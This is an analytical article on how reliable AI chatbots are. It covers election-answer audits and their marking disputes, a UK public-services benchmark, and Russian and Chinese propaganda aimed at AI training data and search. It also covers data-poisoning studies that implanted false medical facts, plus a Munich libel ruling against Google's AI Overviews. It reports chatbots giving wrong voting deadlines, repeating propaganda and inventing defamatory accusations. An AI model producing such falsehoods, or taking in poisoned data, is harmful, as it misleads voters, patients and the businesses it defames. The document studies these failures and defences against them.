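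Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote got a stated fact wrong or gave outdated information. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to any single product.

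The researchers also found a difference between languages that an accuracy rate would not show. Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer in 32% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Other tests of election answers have produced very different headlines. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one by the company Forum AI, and TIME's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports another. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had a panel of experts rate answers and settled disagreements by majority.

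| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | A failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Proof News | Most of the raters judged the answer inaccurate | about half |
| Study reported by Nix | Incomplete or outdated | nearly a third |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | A stated fact wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
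| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The audits also differ in their questions and products, but Forum AI's two figures come from the same answers, so only the marking scheme can explain the gap between them. An audit can reasonably mark more than errors. Michael Pomante of States United, a group that supports state election officials, argues that an accurate answer can still leave voters unprepared if it is incomplete or fails to send them to an official source. But a single percentage that combines wrong dates with poor sources is almost useless to a company trying to fix problems or a regulator seeking to impose a penalty.

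A chatbot may fail to use even a good official record. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for the Washington Post on addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised partnerships that supplied their chatbots with trusted election information.

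### The dispute over the developer interface

The companies replied to NPR in McQue's story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software, so some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive. The non-profit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI's complaint seems to have concerned a different exercise, in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

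The expert panel's test in 2024 had led to the same argument. Meta's Llama 2 gave the false answer that Californians could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it for election questions. Writing in the Las Vegas Sun, the testers conceded that the developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots, but pointed out that the chatbots rely on those interfaces.

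Anthropic's objection is legitimate, because a chatbot's website can add hidden instructions to the model, and a test through the API could miss their effect. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's instructions to improve its replies to people who ask for voting advice. Nobody can type 150,000 questions into a website by hand, but a small sample would be enough to settle the dispute. If someone put 200 randomly chosen voting questions to the ordinary website and a third of the answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, easily small enough to distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in ten. The non-profit could have published such a sample alongside its API results, and Anthropic could have run one itself.

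Anthropic published its own account, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), a month after the election. It reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting, and that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. Those referrals are useful, but Claude could still have given someone the wrong deadline before referring them.

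### Official guidance as the answer key

In the BBC's test, Gemini said that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the change banned their sale and supply. Catching this error doesn't require an editor, because the government explains its rules on its website, gov.uk. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) turns that website into a test of 22,066 questions called CitizenQuery-UK. Several of the researchers work at the Open Data Institute, a research body in London, so the government provides the standard but doesn't mark the answers.

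The researchers copied 2,781 pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions that the pages answer, along with the expected answers. To make the questions sound natural, they gave the model examples of how people ask for advice on Reddit and other forums. Each question has an imagined asker with a particular age, income and region. Government pages often have different rules for different people, such as those under 18 or those who are not British citizens, so the expected answer covers only the rules that apply to the asker.

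A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each response into atomic claims and checks them against the expected answer. If the expected answer contains K facts and the response makes M claims, of which S have support in the expected answer, then

precision = S / M

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expected answer has four facts and a response makes eight claims, four of them supported, then precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is 0.67. The other four claims lower the score even if they are true, because the checker compares claims only with the expected answer. Majithia and colleagues defend this by arguing that a question about public services has one authoritative source, and that the open web contains false and outdated pages. This is mostly right, although guidance only summarises the law, and a court would follow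 the law if the two differed.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average of the 11 models, at 0.87, and Kimi K2 the lowest, at 0.75. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 0.81, but half of its responses scored above 0.95, so a minority of very poor ones must have pulled the average down. Someone asking about a benefit can't tell whether they have received a good response or a very poor one. No model abstained on more than 1.4% of questions.

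However, the recall formula is flawed because it counts supported claims rather than the distinct facts they cover. A response that stated one of the four facts in four different ways would have S = 4 and score a perfect 1, even though it left out the other three.

The published averages suggest that something like this affected the results. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per question than the expected answer had facts. For Haiku to average 0.87, the checker must have counted at least 77% of its claims as supported, on average. Expected answers are only about 500 characters long. If a typical one holds ten facts, Haiku made about 27 claims and the checker found support for about 21 of them in those ten facts. Either the claims overlapped a great deal or the checker was lenient. Human reviewers found little overlap, which suggests the checker was lenient, but they also thought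 its verdicts were close to their own.

The checker was also one of the 11 models. It scored 0.84, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2, but Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

The answer key also consists almost entirely of a model's unreviewed summaries of government pages, since people reviewed only a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. The pages change constantly, so Majithia and colleagues expected parts of the test to be out of date almost as soon as they released it, and they are building software to update it. A company that received a low mark would have good reason to ask for the original page as it stood on the day of the test.

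### Who chooses the questions, and why

The choice of questions can greatly change an audit's result. In the EBU study, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. CitizenQuery-UK has nine questions for each page it draws on, so a page about an obscure form counts as much as the page on child benefit. None of the three audits weights its questions by how often people ask them, so their overall percentages are not the error rates an ordinary user would encounter.

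Two of the audits also come from organisations with a stake in the result. In its report, the EBU asks for more control over how AI companies use broadcasters' work and for AI answers to feature that work more prominently. It also quotes the *Financial Times* as saying it has lost 25% to 30% of the readers who used to arrive from search engines. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, presented the findings to the newspaper trade as part of the same complaint. In the midterm study, the questions based on political attacks covered only attacks on Democratic candidates, and Dewey Digital's head said the data had much to teach for future "AI strategies".

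The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants represent their work. In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. This interest does not make the broadcasters' findings wrong, and they are well placed to judge whether an assistant has misquoted them. But an auditor's interest can affect which faults it looks for and how severely it marks borderline cases. For example, asking the assistants to use one broadcaster's sources makes misattribution easy to find, but most people do not phrase their questions that way, and the instruction may have caused some of the sourcing failures.

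The products change while audits are being carried out and published. In October 2025, the EBU reported on answers the assistants had given in May and June. In the midterm study, the chatbots at first cited social media slightly more than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

The known facts can also change. On 20 October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data that the New York Times and other outlets had included in their collections of polls. According to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), the firm had by then appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. A marker who checked one of those answers on 19 October might well have passed it. An audit therefore has to record when each answer was marked as well as when it was given.

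### What a standing audit would need

Researchers can already test models repeatedly on a large scale. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected 16 million responses from July to November 2024 and tracked how the models' answers shifted, including when companies updated the models. Chara Podimata of MIT, one of the researchers, told Tech Brew (2025) that such research should become a staple of every American election. A standing audit could keep a fixed set of questions to measure change and add new ones each month.

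An outside audit would have to test the products that people use. Auditors would need permission to query the consumer websites automatically, or would at least have to sample answers regularly by hand. Companies would also have to tell them when they change a model or its hidden instructions. Auditors should also pose as different kinds of user. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu interviewed Podimata's colleague Adam Berinsky, who warns voters not to treat AI as a neutral source, though the team thought it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy.

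Outsiders need to see the questions to judge whether they are fair. After each round, the auditor could release the questions and transcripts and write new questions for the next round, so that a company gains little by correcting only the old answers. CitizenQuery-UK already holds back one of its four sets of questions.

At least two people should mark each doubtful answer, one of them from outside the organisation that runs the audit, and the auditor should publish how often they disagree. For voting rules, the office that keeps the record is the natural referee. But Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, based on a meeting of researchers held just before the midterms, that election officials are short of money and expertise for dealing with AI. Somebody would therefore have to pay for the officials' time.

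The companies also need a right of reply before publication, while the marks can still be changed. In the midterm dispute, readers got two statements about the developer interface and no way to choose between them. An auditor could instead send each company the transcript, the official page and the verdict, and allow it a week or two to object. Someone independent of both would rule on the objections. If an error could lead someone to lose their vote, the auditor should report it to the company the same day rather than wait for this process.

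## Propaganda written for AI systems to find

The wrong deadlines and misquotations in these audits were mostly accidents. Governments or their supporters post other false claims online so that people will believe them, and researchers suspect that one Russian operation publishes such claims mainly for AI systems to pick up.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. Its name means "truth" in Russian, and it has no connection with the news site Pravda.ru. The network started in April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, detected it in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites cover 49 countries in dozens of languages, according to *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025), the Ukrainian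 news site Militarnyi's summary of research by the American company NewsGuard.

The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and 67 associated Telegram channels had an average of 43 subscribers. The NewsGuard report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) concludes that the network targets crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

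This evidence is circumstantial. A site with few readers may just be a failure, and people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. But even without knowing what the network's owners intended, auditors can check whether its claims turn up in chatbots' answers.

### Two routes into an answer

Propaganda written for AI systems can reach an answer through training data or live search. A claim that appears often enough in the training data becomes more likely to appear in the model's output. The effect can last until the provider retrains or replaces the model, and the reader sees no link to the source. With live search, an article can appear in answers soon after publication, usually with a link, and the provider can block the site once someone reports it.

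The best evidence for the training route comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. These matches establish that state-written text enters training data in bulk. The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model, further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 examples, its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The experiments measured favourable tone, not false statements, and the researchers believe that most of the influence so far has been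 unintentional.

Live search is most exposed to propaganda where good sources are scarce, which researchers call a data void. One of the Pravda network's stories was that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The app had never been available in Ukraine, so no newspaper had reason to write about the subject before the rumour began. Anyone who searched early would have found mostly the rumour. By contrast, a false story about a well-reported battle would appear among hundreds of accurate accounts.

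Propaganda can reach chatbots by both routes through Wikipedia, which is a common source of training text and a site that chatbots consult. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a catalogue of false claims. For its 2025 report on the network, it tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. According to the German broadcaster DW, it presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question about whether the claim was true, as a leading question that assumed it was, and as a prompt imitating a malign user who wanted a text repeating it. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

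NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false claims from the news. The August figures below come from beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, and the June and July figures come from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The rest come from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and from Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026).

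| Audit | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | News | 18% repeated, 31% no answer |
| March 2025 | Pravda network | 34% repeated, 18% no answer |
| May 2025 | Pravda network | 24% repeated or no answer |
| June 2025 | News | 40% repeated or no answer |
| July 2025 | News | 20% repeated, 5% no answer |
| August 2025 | News | 35% repeated, none unanswered |
| January 2026 | News | More than 28% repeated |
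| August 2026 | Pro-China, Western chatbots only | 24% repeated or no answer |

The rise in wrong answers from 18% to 35% made headlines, but the share of claims that chatbots debunked also rose that year, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that their makers had told them to decline less and had given them access to the web, which improved some answers and made others worse. Whether the chatbots got worse overall depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer lost one point, as on AA-Omniscience, they would have scored 33 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. If each lost half a point, their score would have risen from 42 to 47.5.

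No clear trend has emerged since. The combined failure rate fell from 40% to 25% between June and July 2025, so quickly that changes in the models are probably not the reason. The January 2026 audit used only ten claims, so a single claim that fooled every chatbot in every wording would have added ten percentage points. The 2026 figures are lower than the 35% of August 2025, but they come from different claims.

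Failure rates also depend on language. In a seven-language audit, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, reported rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Because NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, a chatbot can have a high failure rate without repeating many falsehoods. Lin and Blachez found that seven Chinese chatbots failed on 53% of pro-China claims, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

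### A much lower estimate

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence of successful "grooming", the deliberate seeding of text for AI systems to absorb. On 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report on the network, the four researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim.

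A Pravda site appeared among the sources of 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used it to support a false claim. Data voids seemed to explain when the links appeared. Three questions about widely debunked claims drew no Pravda links, while five about obscure claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, drew 20. The other 14 came from five questions adapted from NewsGuard's report.

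Much of the gap between 5% and 34% probably comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. The researchers asked whether Zelenskyy had banned it, and *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov et al., 2025) lists no Pravda links for that question. A "why" question presupposes that the event happened, so a model has to reject the premise to answer well. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a similar weakness in six commercial chatbots, which did much worse on news questions when the prompts were imperfect.

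A third of NewsGuard's prompts, the malign ones, asked for propaganda outright. A chatbot that complies helps a propagandist but does not mislead the person who asked. NewsGuard's average could be correct even if neutral questions seldom went wrong. For instance, hypothetical failure rates of 8% for neutral questions, 24% for leading ones and 70% for malign ones would average 34%. Publishing the three rates separately would let readers pick the one that matters to them. For example, the rate for leading questions is a reasonable test of what happens to someone who has already seen the rumour and believes it.

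The two studies also tested different chatbots and counted repeated claims differently. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard treated some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation, and that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or marking rules. Without those, nobody can work out how much each difference between the studies contributed to their different results.

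The lower estimate also has problems, because its 416 answers come from only 13 questions and its averages hide large differences between products. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Copilot gave almost all of the answers that cited Pravda sites, which means roughly three in ten of its answers cited them. The study is also weak evidence about training data. As Alyukov and colleagues explain in *Additional methodological details* (2025), the chatbots decided whether to search the web, and a claim learned in training leaves no link. Seventeen of the 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link for support, and these may have come from training text, other websites or the model accepting the question's premise.

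Data voids do not rule out manipulation either. Riddle, a Russia analysis site, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because propaganda does best where there is little else to read. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. Their argument is about intent, but a network that republishes everything will fill some gaps without trying to.

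### How chatbots compare with search engines

Neither study compared chatbots with the search engines people used before, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did. Its July 2026 test with NewsGuard covered 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question about each and no malign prompts. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often by a comparable standard, which was not challenging the story at all.

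The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while most of the summaries Bing produced did not. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Google is right that the queries are rare, and this is true of all these audits because they choose questions about existing false stories.

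The second objection is weaker. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers said to have stayed illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and many readers would have stopped reading by then.

### False medical facts in training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the training route directly in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine. They trained models on a standard text collection after replacing a small share of the tokens with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, was enough to make a model more likely to produce harmful medical errors. In one experiment on vaccines, harmful content rose by 4.8%.

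That is a modest increase, but the standard medical benchmarks did not reveal it, because the altered models scored as well as clean ones. An earlier paper, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, reported a similar outcome with a different method. Researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a finished model's weights, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. A regulator who relied on benchmark scores would have passed the altered models in both studies.

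Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking what a model writes. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". Software extracts the medical claims from an answer, puts them in the same form and looks them up. It flags any claim that the graph does not contain, such as "metformin treats measles".

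The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of warnings that are correct, using the same formula as the CitizenQuery-UK score, so about one warning in five must have been a false alarm. That might be acceptable if a doctor reviews the warnings, but it would be irritating in a product that deleted the flagged sentences without review. New discoveries would also trigger warnings until someone added them to the graph.

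This defence works equally well against propaganda, honest errors and hallucinations because it does not depend on where the falsehood came from. But it needs a maintained record of the subject, and although medicine has several, nothing similar exists for this morning's news. A graph with no entry on Truth Social in Ukraine would flag both the rumour and its denial.

### Rating, blocking and licensing sources

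For news, most proposed remedies judge the source instead of the claim. The simplest is a blocklist, which the Latvian company Tilde used to prepare the training text for a language model covering 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that they removed the Pravda network and other domains the EU has sanctioned, a step they regard as a legal obligation.

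Blocklists are limited because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and copies its material from elsewhere. Even blocking every Pravda site would leave the original articles in place. The Chinese data suggest that this second problem is serious. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state media came from a known government or news site, so a filter based on a list of such sites would have missed the other 88%.

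Ratings are more flexible, because a system can give a low-rated site less weight without excluding it. NewsGuard tested this remedy and reports in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* that leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, while a model with NewsGuard's safeguards repeated none. The result is encouraging, but NewsGuard supplied the filters, wrote the questions and marked the answers. If the filters drew on the same catalogue of false claims as the questions, the model had in effect been given the answers. A better test would use claims NewsGuard had not yet catalogued and have someone else mark the results.

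A good rating also does not guarantee that a particular story is accurate. In June 2025, several outlets reported that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard notes that the outlets included The Telegraph, which it rated 75 out of 100, and News.com.au, which it rated 100.

An allow-list goes further and lets a system use only approved sources. This should keep out most new propaganda sites, but also many honest ones. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English, which it could not have done if it were limited to large English-language newspapers. A system restricted to approved sources should abstain when it finds nothing, but the tests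 of grounding suggest that some products would answer anyway.

Licensed archives are a kind of allow-list that the provider pays for. They come with editors and corrections, and the fees could help pay for reporting on neglected subjects. But no archive contains a denial of a rumour its reporters never heard, and fact-checks probably help more in those cases. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models may handle false stories much better once their training data includes fact-checking articles. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill gaps in coverage before propagandists do, and pass warnings about sparse search results on to chatbots.

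A provenance record attached to a page or image shows who first published it and when, with a digital signature that makes tampering detectable. Using these records, a system could count 150 copies of a Russian state article as one source. But a propaganda site has no reason to attach an honest record. Providers would have to treat a missing record as a bad sign, which would penalise small publishers that had not adopted the technology. Comparing the texts themselves, as Waight and colleagues did, needs no cooperation from the publisher and might achieve much of the same result.

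### The power to rate sources

Whoever rates sources for a widely used chatbot influences what millions of people read as fact, usually without those people knowing it. The rater may be a private company or a government, and a low rating could remove an outlet from the chatbot's answers even when the outlet is right.

Tilde's model shows how easily a filter can remove more than its target. After removing the sanctioned sites, the developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, so they used software to sort the text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. That will have removed some propaganda, along with any honest Russian-language history or reporting on the same topics, and may have created a data void in the model. The paper's main benchmarks cover grammar, reading, exam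 questions and translation, so they do not measure whether the model's answers about the war became more accurate.

Bergmanis and colleagues at least described what they had done, and other developers can copy the model's design without copying that choice. A commercial provider that applied the same filter without disclosing it would be much harder to challenge. People who dislike a rating will call it biased whatever its merits (Vladimir Putin complained in 2023 that Western search engines and AI models ignore Russian culture). An appeal procedure therefore has to separate complaints about evidence from complaints about the result.

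A search system has to put some pages above others, so it rates sources in effect even if its developers refuse to rate them explicitly. If it ranks pages by how often a claim appears, it favors whoever publishes the most copies. Developers can either let outsiders inspect the ratings or leave them hidden in a ranking formula.

Some protections are straightforward. The rater can publish its criteria and each outlet's score, let outlets appeal to someone independent, and correct scores openly. The organisation that sells the ratings should not also run the audit of whether they work. Providers can use several raters and investigate disagreements between them. At least in live search, they can also show a low rating next to a source instead of removing it, so that readers can judge for themselves. In the Harvard Kennedy School study, only one of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without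 endorsing its claim identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third of the 30 presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

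## Who answers for a false statement: the Munich ruling and the American libel suits

A business that an AI answer has falsely accused of fraud can sue for libel. Libel law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and a judge can order the speaker to stop making them or to pay damages. The law developed around newspapers, where an author chose the words and an editor approved them. When a language model generates an accusation, usually nobody at the provider has read it. Courts in Germany and the United States have started to decide whether the provider is liable anyway.

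### A scam that belonged to someone else

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints. In January 2026, when people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche", meaning a scam. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices and that people often saw it as a scam.

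The overview then listed signs of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, demands for money from customers who had already paid, and frequent name changes. It advised readers not to pay unjustified bills and to send objections by registered post. Six days later, a second overview described surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls. Both overviews linked the shop to unrelated companies. Both also cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and never mentioned the publishing house or its subsidiary, GeraMond.

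On 2 February, lawyers for the two publishers emailed Google to demand that it stop. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared eight days later, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point, new overviews began warning users not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company. So Google's system could produce the right answer, but the publishers had no assurance that it would keep doing so.

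They asked LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, for an interim injunction, which is an order that stops someone's conduct before a full trial. The court granted most of the request on 28 May.

### Why the court treated the words as Google's own

German law distinguishes between people who violate someone's rights directly and people who contribute to another's violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have long put search engines in the second group. A search engine that lists a libellous page has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews, too, only display other people's information. On that view, it was not liable to the publishers, because it could not immediately tell whether Verlagshaus24 was connected with the other companies.

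The court rejected this argument because the overviews presented the material in their own words and order. None of the linked pages answered the user's question with "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings or finished with advice. The court also reasoned that Google has to answer for the results because it chose to offer the system and alone influences its algorithms.

The court's second reason, which it introduced with "above all", was that the overviews contained claims found in none of the sources. The linked pages contained no connection between the publishers and the other companies, and no accusation that the publishers often changed their names.

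The third was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the law firm had written nothing about them. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, it could have left up any false accusation that took some work to disprove.

These reasons do not all apply to every false overview. Suppose an overview accurately summarises a libellous blog post. The claim then has a source, and the victim can sue the blogger, so only the first reason remains. The Munich court was willing to rely on that reason. Some of the accusations, such as the claim that letters went unanswered, resembled complaints in online customer reviews, and the court held that Google had made them its own by rewording them. An appeal court could still uphold the ruling for invented claims and reject it for paraphrased ones.

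Google also relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court refused to make search engines check pages before listing them. It reasoned that the internet would be practically unusable without search engines, that a general duty to check could put them out of business, and that they have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges thought an AI Overview was different on each point. In their view, ordinary links already make the web usable, so the overview is a convenience, and Google can check it against the pages behind it without contacting anyone. Researchers already automate this grounding check, which should have caught the main error, since the cited article did not mention the publishers.

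The other precedent was the autocomplete judgment of 2013, under which Google had to prevent unlawful suggestions only once it knew of one. The Munich court distinguished that case because autocomplete proposes a question, whereas an overview answers it. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check an overview should also begin only with a complaint, but they did not have to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. The ruling therefore leaves open what a provider owes to people who have not yet complained. The judges refused, however, to limit the duty to obvious violations.

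At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, judging front-page headlines on their own because many people read nothing else. The overviews were complete statements and gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of its usefulness. In a statement to The Decoder, Google still says that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

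### Fact, opinion and the burden of proof

The court examined each accusation separately. Under German law, a statement is factual if evidence could prove or disprove it. An opinion cannot be true or false, and it has wider protection even if it is harsh or unreasonable.

| Claim about the publishers | Type | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Banned, because it rested on a false connection with other companies |
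| Connected with those companies | Fact | Banned, because a sworn statement denied it and Google had no evidence for it |
| Lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Banned, because no facts supported it |
| Send surprise bills after phone calls | Fact | Banned, because it came from the article about another business |
| Demand payment twice, change names, withhold digital content, ignore letters | Fact | Banned, because Google could not show that it was true |
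| Work with a debt-collection agency | Fact | Allowed, because it was not damaging enough and the publishers offered no evidence against it |
| Sell subscriptions dubiously and collect debts | Reader's inference | Allowed, because the court found it in neither overview |

"Known for dubious practices" mixes a fact (many people know something about the company) with a judgement (the practices are dubious). The court could not separate the two, so it treated the whole claim as an opinion. It then weighed Google's freedom of expression against the harm to the publishers. An opinion deserves less protection if it rests on a false fact, and this one rested mainly on the supposed connection with the other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the text came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions. They saw Google as mainly doing business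 and only secondarily taking part in public debate.

The burden of proof mattered a good deal for the factual claims. Someone who sues over a statement normally has to show that it is false, but in German courts the speaker must show that it is true if it seriously damages a reputation. Google submitted negative reviews from several websites, but the court found that they mostly concerned poor service, that unknown people had written them, and that review sites do not check such posts. Google also had not shown that any person or software had examined the claims before they appeared.

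LG München I therefore treated the accusations as untrue "in procedural terms". The judges decided that Google had to supply evidence and had not done so. They did not investigate whether Verlagshaus24 answers its letters. These were fast proceedings, in which a sworn statement can be enough. A court's finding counts as an established fact, but an engineer using this judgment to correct a model would learn more about what Google failed to prove than about the shop.

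The publishers lost, however, on the claim about the debt-collection agency, and Google may keep making it whether or not it is true. Many respectable companies use such agencies, so the burden of proof stayed with the publishers, and their sworn statement did not mention the subject.

The court's treatment of the last claim in the table is puzzling. It said that neither overview contained the claim and that a reader could at most have inferred it. But the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a warning to be extremely careful because this is a known scheme that sells subscriptions dubiously and collects debts. Perhaps the judges thought those words described the scheme and not the publishers. If so, they did not explain why.

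### The injunction and the other German rulings

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, and its managers could in theory be detained. Google argued that there was no danger of repetition because the texts no longer appeared. The court disagreed, since Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the claims again. It also declined to limit the order to Germany. The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, because German law does not require fault for an injunction. They would have had to prove fault to get damages, but they did not ask for any.

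Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal. It told The Decoder (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*) that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews display web content. A few days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court had reached the opposite conclusion in a different kind of case. It treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google is only indirectly liable.

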